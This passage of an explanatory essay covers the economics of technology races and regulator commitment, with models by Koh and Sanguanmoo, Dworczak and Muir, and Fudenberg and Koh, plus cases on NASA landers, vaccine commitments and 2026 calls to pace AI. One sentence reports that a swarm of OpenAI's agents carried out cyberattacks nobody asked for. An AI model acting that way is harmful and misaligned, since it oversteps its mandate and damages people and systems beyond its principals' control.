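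A rule-maker could instead look for a rule that it would never want to replace. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this with one regulator and one firm. The firm decides how far to scale up a technology, such as an AI system, that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. It can't scale back down. Both learn about the technology from its use and as time passes, and the firm may know more than the regulator. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it bears only part of any harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

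An *adaptive speed limit* sets the highest level the technology may reach by each date. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would go if it ran the project itself with only its own information. The limit changes as the regulator learns, and the firm pays no tax as long as it complies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about the adaptive speed limit. The first is that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm may know and however willing it may be to take risks. This holds because a firm more willing to take risks than the regulator will go slower than the limit only when caution is also good for society. The second is that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee.

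Their definition of time-consistency is precise. After any course of events, there must be no replacement rule that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They list three ways a rule can fail this test:

- The firm may change its pace in order to influence the next rule.
- The regulator may learn enough to rule out the kinds of firm that had justified the original rule.
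- Once the technology has grown, the regulator may no longer want to carry out what it announced.

For example, a rule could offer the same guarantee by rewarding the firm for going right up to the limit. But the regulator would later want to remove the reward so that a firm with bad news would feel free to stop.

The speed limit meets the definition because the regulator would choose it at each date anyway. But the main purpose of a guarantee for the leader is to change what firms do before anyone leads, so the theorems don't show that the guarantee is credible. The model also has only one firm, so the theorems don't show whether a speed limit would hold in a race. A regulator with a slow domestic firm and a fast foreign one would be tempted to raise the limit. The definition is also fairly lenient, because a regulator that felt sure what kind of firm it faced might still prefer another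 rule.

### Rights that a later government must buy back

A rule-maker can also restrain its later self by granting rights. *A mechanism-design approach to property rights* (Dworczak and Muir, 2023) models a designer who gives a firm rights over a resource before the firm decides whether to invest. Later a rule-maker, who may be the same designer with different priorities, sets the final terms. It can buy the rights back but can't cancel them, so the firm always ends up at least as well off as it would be by exercising them.

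Dworczak and Muir prove that the designer never needs to offer more than two rights. One is an option to take control of the resource at a price fixed in advance. The other may be a cash payment if a contract can depend on whether the firm invested. If it can't, the second right may be free but partial, such as a fixed chance of getting control. Full ownership is usually not the best right to grant, because moving the resource to a better use later becomes expensive.

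A similar contract would help the battery agency. Suppose the leader gets the sole right to the second step, but the agency may pay the leader $2.5 million to let the laggard continue. Because delay costs $10 million a year, the agency will pay. The leader then expects 7.5 + 2.5 = $10 million, the same as under the guarantee, and the laggard expects $1.5 million. At the start each firm expects $4.75 million, so both build laboratories, and the battery arrives after fifteen months. This is sooner than with the guarantee, and the agency keeps its freedom to change course.

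The contract needs to fix the price beforehand, or the leader could demand most of what the agency stood to gain. The contract also leaves the lead worth $8.5 million, compared with $6 million with no rule, so firms still have more reason to hurry at the start. Dworczak and Muir's model has a single firm, so it leaves out the competition to earn the right.

They also apply their approach to patents. A patent office that later gives extra weight to customers will be most reluctant to protect products that are cheap to make, since customers would gain most from competition there. But these are the products whose inventors gain most from a patent. In their main case, the best policy commits the office to a standard of review that ignores how profitable the product is.

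A rule-maker's knowledge can also affect whether firms trust it. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who can fix today's terms but not tomorrow's. Someone who reveals private information today may get worse terms tomorrow, so the designer must also decide how much to learn. An auditor could tell the battery agency that a firm's electrolyte works without revealing how much it would cost the firm to finish the battery. The agency would then find it harder to cut the prize to the lowest sum the firm would accept.

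### NASA's lunar landers

A lead can be worth less when the funder remains free to hire a rival, as NASA did when buying crewed Moon landers. In 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to build the lander for its Artemis III mission, under a firm-fixed-price contract of $2.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov. SpaceX's rival Blue Origin protested to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and then sued. Blue Origin lost both times, according to The Space Review, but NASA soon decided to buy a second lander. In 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract for the later Artemis V mission, worth roughly $3 billion according to 2LT International News.

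On 20 October 2025, NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, said that SpaceX was behind schedule and that he would reopen its Artemis III contract. Via Satellite's *NASA Acting Admin Duffy Says SpaceX is Delayed on Moon Lander* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're not going to wait for one company." NASA asked SpaceX and Blue Origin for faster plans by 29 October. Flying's *SpaceX, Blue Origin Share New Lunar Landing Profiles* reports that both sent revised plans and that SpaceX defended its progress.

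In March 2026 NASA changed the contest again. Artemis III is now a test in Earth orbit, due in 2027, in which astronauts will try to dock with both companies' landers. Scientific American reports that the first crewed landing has moved to Artemis IV. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA hopes to land in 2028 and will not choose between the landers until testing makes the choice obvious.

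The loser will have work too. NASA intends to have SpaceX deliver a rover in fiscal year 2032 at the earliest and Blue Origin a habitat in 2033 at the earliest, according to *NASA's Human Landing System*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Creech. In November 2026 NASA announced a $10 billion framework under which SpaceX, Blue Origin and six other companies will compete to make deliveries to the Moon (Baehr 2026, *NASA unveils $10B Moon base contract*).

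Winning the 2021 contract did not entitle SpaceX to a future without rivals, so it would be unfair to call this a broken guarantee. But within five years SpaceX had gone from sole winner to one of two candidates for the same landing. A company that loses NASA's next contest will have good reason to keep working and lobbying, and the winner will have reason to value its lead less. As in the battery race, that should reduce the pressure to win by any means, but effort is still duplicated, because NASA is paying for two very different landers.

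NASA may still have been right to change course. A second lander is valuable insurance if the first is late, and SpaceX did not cause all the delays. When NASA moved Artemis III from 2025 to mid-2027, it cited problems with the Orion capsule, which Lockheed Martin designed. The fixed price removes one form of soft budget constraint, since it normally leaves SpaceX to cover its own overruns, but it does not stop NASA from funding a competitor.

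### A vaccine commitment that held

Vaccine makers face a similar risk. Governments want a company to develop a vaccine and build factories, but once it has, they would rather bargain for a low price. In Dworczak and Muir's version of this problem, the best contract for a costly vaccine combines a lump sum for developing it with a guaranteed price per dose. An *advance market commitment* is a real contract of this general kind, in which donors promise in advance to pay a set price for a vaccine that meets a published standard.

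In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis in young children. They signed the legal agreements in 2009. A manufacturer that joined would receive $7 a dose at first, half of it from the donors' fund. In return it had to keep supplying poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose.

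GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in March 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. The target was 200 million doses a year, so each company was entitled to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough to add $3.50 to the price of about the first 64 million doses from each company, roughly a fifth of what it had agreed to supply.

Several features made it hard for the donors to back out. The World Bank committed to transfer the money on schedule even if a donor failed to pay. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the standard, so the donors could not reject one to save money. The contracts also fixed the price and each company's share of the fund before the companies expanded production.

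In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. In poor countries, pneumococcal vaccination caught up with the global rate several years faster than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two vaccines differed in other ways and Kremer was a leading proponent of such commitments. Both companies' vaccines were already far along in development in 2007, so the case is better evidence that a binding promise can get factories built than that it can start new research. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had overpaid two large companies.

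The donors' promise was easier to keep than the battery agency's because they promised to pay any company that qualified and never promised to refuse anyone. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined in 2020.

### Ways to bind a rule-maker

In *escrow*, a third party holds the money and releases it when someone independent confirms that the recipient has met the conditions. This protects the leader against a cut in its prize, but not against the agency reviving the laggard with money from elsewhere. Binding contracts have the same gap unless they make the agency pay compensation for reviving the laggard, as in the $2.5 million clause above.

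An independent trustee can help if its instructions leave out the reasons that would tempt a government to break its promise, such as protecting jobs at the losing firm. But a legislature can still vote that firm a separate grant. Kydland and Prescott suggest delaying when new rules take effect, for example by two years, to make a change of mind less useful. In the battery race, a leader working alone has an 86 percent chance of finishing within two years, so a revision would usually come too late to matter. Kydland and Prescott also favour simple rules, because everybody can see when a policymaker breaks one. "Fund only the first firm whose electrolyte passes this test" is easier to police than "fund the most promising firm".

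Reputation gives a funder a reason to keep its promise only if it runs races often. Suppose the battery agency gains $1.5 million by breaking its promise, but firms never trust it again, which costs the agency $1.25 million in every later race. At a discount rate of 5 percent, keeping the promise pays if there is a new race at least every twelve years. An official who expects to leave office soon, and so discounts the future at 20 percent, would keep it only if there were a race at least every three years. For a technology that is invented only once, reputation offers very little protection.

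### When the leader turns out to be unsafe

A promise that nobody can break is dangerous if, for example, the leader's electrolyte turns out to catch fire. The agency should be able to reopen the race when it learns something new about the technology, but not merely because the firms have already done their early work. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, that a rule can allow for new knowledge. In their model, the best protection against what a regulator doesn't know is an entry fee followed by free experimentation up to a hard limit, which the regulator moves as it learns. A tax that merely rises with the amount of research can fail badly, because a firm that has seen no accidents may grow more confident and continue long after the regulator would want it to stop.

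The battery contract could name a safety test and let the laggard return, with no compensation to the leader, if the leader fails the test. An outside laboratory should run the test, because the agency would save $2.5 million by declaring the leader unsafe and the laggard would have reason to accuse the leader.

The laggard must also still exist. If rebuilding its laboratory would cost $3.75 million and keeping it closed but intact costs $0.2 million, the agency should preserve the laboratory whenever the leader has more than about a 5 percent chance of failing the test. But a laboratory that is ready to reopen also makes it easier to break the guarantee for other reasons, so the agency should preserve it only if the contract makes breaking the guarantee for those reasons expensive.

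## Can the racing firms enforce a rule themselves?

If no outside body can enforce a rule, it will hold only if each firm wants to follow it, given how its rivals will respond. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would rather slow down if every competitor did the same. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and ask how far firms in that position would go.

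### How far a dangerous race goes

Suppose two firms already sell batteries and keep making them denser. At some unknown density, the cells will explode so badly that governments ban the technology and both firms lose everything. Only the more advanced firm adds to this danger, because it alone is trying new densities. A firm that stops increasing density cannot start again. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep selling their existing batteries.

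In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's expected payoff is

∫ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) π(own level, rival's level) ds

added up over all future time s. Here r is the discount rate, Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated by time s, and π is yearly profit, which rises with the firm's own level and falls with its rival's.

Suppose the firms are level. If one works for another year while the other makes no progress, its profit rises by 10 percent, half from having a better battery and half from taking customers. The hazard rate of a ban starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of progress.

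If a firm's rival has stopped at the same level, going on raises all the firm's future profits by 10 percent a year but puts all of them at risk at the current hazard rate. The firm therefore stops when the hazard rate reaches 10 percent, after ten years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology goes no further than this in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

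To see why, suppose one firm has already stopped when the second reaches year ten. The second firm gains nothing by going on, so it stops too. Now suppose both are still active. Either can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop immediately. Going on would leave it worse off than stopping even if its rival stopped, and worse still if its rival kept advancing, so neither firm goes past year ten.

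There is also a floor, at the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In the example this is about 8.1 years, because a firm that is far ahead has fewer customers left to win. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never makes a firm's own progress less valuable, so the last firm still working has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival has made none. The two firms can't both plan to stop at the same earlier date either, because each would gain by continuing alone a little longer.

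| The technology stops advancing after | Reason | Chance of a ban by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Best for the two firms together | 12% |
| 8.1 years | Floor | 28% |
| 10 years | Ceiling | 39% |

The firms would prefer to stop at five years because, when both advance, neither takes customers from the other and profits grow by only 5 percent a year. Being able to see each other's progress keeps them from racing forever, but it doesn't get them to stop at the point they would choose together. A rule that makes being ahead more valuable widens the gap between that point and the ceiling. If the gain from taking customers doubled, the ceiling would move to 15 years and the chance of a ban by then would rise to 68 percent, while the best stopping point for the pair would still be year five.

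### When news of a stop travels slowly

The proof of the ceiling assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped. Suppose instead that the news arrives after a random delay. Two firms are level in the race, and each earns $10 million a year. Both have passed the ceiling and reached a point where the hazard rate is a constant 12 percent. A year of progress raises a firm's own profit by 10 percent and cuts its rival's by 5 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

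If both firms stop now, each can expect $100 million. If both race forever, each expects $58.8 million, and the ban is certain to come eventually. A firm that stops while its rival never notices expects only $37 million, because it loses customers every year and the danger continues.

Racing forever becomes an equilibrium under Fudenberg and Koh's formula if firms take more than seven years on average to notice a stop. Stopping together may still be possible, but neither firm would stop first. If firms notice sooner, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, since the firm that stops second gets some extra progress, and this can carry the technology past the ceiling. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in noticing a stop.

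### When a firm doubts its rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy". Suppose each battery firm believes the other is 75 percent likely to be rational. The table shows a firm's expected profit in millions of dollars. The two middle columns assume that a rational rival stops today, and the two right columns assume that it races until it notices that the firm has stopped.

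| Average time to notice a stop | Stop today as well | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 84.3 | 83.6 | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| 5 years | 84.3 | 85.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 years | 84.3 | 87.3 | 67.7 | 58.8 |

With an eight-year delay, two rational firms can agree on a date and both stop, because waiting for proof would take too long. They may also race forever, since neither would stop first. With a five-year delay, waiting for proof is the better choice, because it protects a firm from stopping while a crazy rival keeps racing, and the firm now loses less by waiting. But if both firms wait, neither gets its proof, and neither gains by stopping first. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster, even though the firms can see each other better.

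A firm gains by stopping first only when detection becomes much faster. With a two-year delay, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 14 percent. A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none, and a rule-maker who can manage only a partial improvement should also look for ways to build trust. With the five-year delay, raising each firm's confidence in the other from 75 to 78 percent would make stopping together possible again.

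These results depend on the danger ending when firms stop. If the danger stayed at the level it had reached, firms would have reason to stop only to avoid a further increase, so a high but steady danger would not slow them. Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having "nothing left to lose". The ceiling also disappears if firms can stop and later resume, because rivals can then threaten to resume.

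### Letting the laggard catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster can happen whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the *safety threshold*, the level that safety research can handle. Pausing removes the danger only once safety research has caught up.

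They study a *pacing strategy* with these instructions:

- A laggard works at full speed until it draws level.
- A leader may press on for a while, but then holds back until the laggard or the safety threshold catches up.
- Level firms advance together with the safety threshold. If they are below it, they race up to it. If they are slightly above it, they pause.
- Level firms that are far above the threshold race, because waiting for safety would take too long to be worthwhile.

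Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and profits respond to progress as before. A firm that earns $10 million a year has just reached the threshold and is two years of full-speed work ahead of its rival. The hazard rate above the threshold is 4 percent a year. If the leader slows to match safety, the rival catches up in four years.

The leader gains from slowing down only if the laggard also holds back once it has caught up. The leader expects $111 million from racing. It expects $122 million from slowing down if both firms then keep pace with safety, but only $107 million if the laggard races on.

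Whether the firms behave this way depends on the danger. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (10 percent here) and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit (5 percent). Fudenberg and Koh look at *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which firms react only to current positions, not to how they reached them. They find three regions.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | In the example | Result |
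|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 2.5% | Always racing is an equilibrium; lasting pacing is not |
| Between the two limits | 2.5% to 5% | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 5% | Pacing is an equilibrium; always racing is not |

The lower limit comes from comparing two futures that the firms share. Racing together makes profits grow by 5 percent a year, while keeping pace with safety makes them grow by 2.5 percent. If the hazard is below the difference, both firms prefer to race. The upper limit comes from a leader whose rival always races. Slowing to half speed costs it 5 percent of profit growth a year, so when the hazard is higher than that, it would rather slow down for a time whatever its rival does. (If the hazard grows as the technology gets further ahead, the economists replace it with an average that gives the same value to racing.)

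Between the limits, the firms face a coordination problem. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Faster safety research helps because the firms then give up less speed to keep pace with it. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the limits would fall to 1 and 2 percent.

Firms can also react to past choices. Under a *grim trigger*, both keep pace with safety until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. The threat is believable when the hazard is below the upper limit, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this range the trigger sustains lasting pacing exactly when both firms would rather pace together than race together at every level they will reach. Above the upper limit the threat isn't believable, but the firms don't need it. If profits grow quickly enough to outweigh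 discounting and danger, firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to push ahead.

Under this arrangement, the leader lets its lead disappear and in return shares a safer market with an equal, which is nearly the opposite of guaranteeing the leader an advantage. A guarantee would make this restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a rule adds five percentage points both to what a firm gains from its own progress and to what it loses from its rival's. The lower limit stays at 2.5 percent, but racing can persist up to a hazard of 7.5 percent instead of 5. At a hazard of 4 percent, the largest lead that a firm at the threshold would give up shrinks from 5.5 years of work to 2.2.

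Pacing does little to reduce duplicated effort, however. The laggard repeats everything the leader has done, and at full speed. Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so this repetition doesn't count as waste there, but a funder supporting both laboratories would pay for the same work twice.

### Hidden progress

A firm can work on a product for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model internally and deploying it, and assume that profits and danger arise only on deployment. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the rival can never catch up.

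The table shows the longest lag at which pacing survives in the example, from their formula for a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 2.6% | 6.5 months |
| 3% | 2.9 years |
| 4% | 11 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the technology is more dangerous, firms have a strong reason of their own to hold back, even if they can't check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models.

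All of this assumes the firms agree on where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. A firm that believes the hazard is 2 percent will race, and a rival that believes it is 4 percent can't easily tell whether the first firm is mistaken or greedy. The model also has only two firms. At moderate levels of danger, a third firm that ignored the plan would make the other two race again.

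### Paying the laggard to give up

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager consider a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up a risky technology in return for knowledge about something else. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival differs because the laggard would both stop and provide the help.

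Suppose a new battery is worth $100 million to whoever finishes first, and the laggard would have to spend another $10 million to stay in the race. The leader also has a method for recycling old batteries. The method is worth $25 million to the laggard, and sharing it would cost the leader $5 million in lost sales.

If the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning, it expects to gain $10 million by racing, and its racing costs the leader $20 million in expected winnings. Both do better if the leader shares the recycling method and the laggard stops.

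Neither firm can safely go first. If the laggard received the whole method at once, it could start racing again. If it tore down its battery laboratory first, the leader would save $5 million by sharing nothing. The laggard therefore has to stay able to return to the race, and the leader has to share its knowledge in instalments. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could restart, and the laggard stays out because restarting would end the sharing. Under a government's guarantee to the leader, a laboratory kept ready to reopen was a temptation to break the promise, but here it gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

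The gap between the firms has to be moderate. If the laggard's chance of winning is below 10 percent, racing isn't worth its cost, so the threat is empty and the leader has no reason to pay. If the chance is above 35 percent, racing is worth more than $25 million, and the recycling method can't buy the laggard off.

Such a bargain also needs a steady supply of new knowledge, since the laggard would have nothing to lose after the final instalment. And the knowledge must not help much with the risky technology. If the laggard could use the recycling method to work out how to build the new battery, each instalment would narrow the gap until the laggard preferred to race.

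### Pledges with penalties

Firms can also sign a pledge and agree to punish anyone who breaks it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) studies this with an *evolutionary* model, in which firms tend to copy whichever behaviour has been earning more instead of calculating an equilibrium.

In a simple version, two firms race repeatedly for a prize. An unsafe firm works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is below a third, the firms earn more on average when both are unsafe, because the extra speed is worth the risk. Above a third, they earn more when both are safe. But an unsafe firm always finishes ahead of a safe one, so firms that copy more successful rivals tend to become unsafe until the chance of a disaster reaches about 78 percent. Between a third and 78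 percent, copying therefore leaves firms worse off than if they were all safe.

Punishing every unsafe firm can correct this, but it also punishes speed when speed is worth the risk. Han and colleagues instead let firms choose whether to make a binding agreement, and sanction only those that sign and then break it. They find that this leads to socially beneficial outcomes across the situations they consider, whether other firms or an institution apply the sanctions.

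For instance, suppose the prize is $100 million, a safe race takes a year, and a disaster has a 50 percent chance. Two safe firms earn $50 million a year each on average, and two unsafe firms earn $37.5 million each, so both have reason to sign a pledge that binds only if the other signs. A firm that signed and then cheated would earn $75 million a year, so the sanction must cost it more than $25 million a year. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two unsafe firms would earn $60 million each, so neither would sign and the sanction would never apply.

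The pledge reduces the work of enforcement, since the enforcer has to watch only the firms that signed, but someone must still detect cheating and be willing to impose the penalty. Firms sign readily only because each one bears the harm from its own disasters. If most of the harm fell on the public, firms would not sign at levels of danger where everyone else wanted them to.

### The 2026 calls to pace AI

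In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone and that the tools to slow everyone down don't yet exist. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

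On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes three steps.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
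2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Putting the agreement into practice is harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

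The models help explain the order of the steps. Evaluators inside a company shorten the time before rivals learn that it has sped up, which makes an agreement on speed easier to keep. Anthropic can take this step alone at fairly low risk, because being watched doesn't require it to slow down first. But *Racing to Ruin* warns that if companies strongly doubt one another, somewhat better monitoring may lead each to wait for proof that the others have slowed.

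Amodei also gives a reason for pacing that the formal models leave out. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the AI systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If Amodei is right, it advances faster once there are capable systems to study, so the timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length.

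Critics object that pacing would protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly serve incumbents and their profits. The worry is reasonable, because rivals that agree to slow down can look much like a cartel, and rules written around a few large companies may be expensive for newcomers to meet. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations that it is trying to capture the regulators.

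The strength of the objection depends on which firms the limit binds. Under the pacing strategy, only firms at the frontier hold back, and a laggard may work at full speed until it catches up. This would help newcomers, whereas laggards would have little reason to accept a limit on every firm's rate of progress, because it would keep them behind. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let leading developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That makes it easier for leaders to agree, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader does give up its advantage, which is partly why the arrangement holds without an enforcer.

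The first collective result was a modest one. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, which is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is close to the pledges that Han and colleagues study, but it lacks the sanctions that make those pledges work.

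In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He reports that outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at the leading companies. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. By asking for a law, he in effect concedes that the companies probably can't hold one another to a slower pace by themselves.

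The sequel also rules out a complete pause, partly because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports safety coordination with China and welcomes a White House move to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but he wants to keep export controls on China. In Stafford and Trager's terms, this approach aims to keep the laggard far behind instead of offering it something in return for stopping. That may work while the gap is wide. If China came close enough to have a good chance of winning, it would have little reason to hold back, and a hotline would add little incentive.

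On 2 December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Amodei's principles one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), which includes a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Two of the leading rivals thus say they want to pace. Firms in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model want this as well, but racing is an equilibrium there too.
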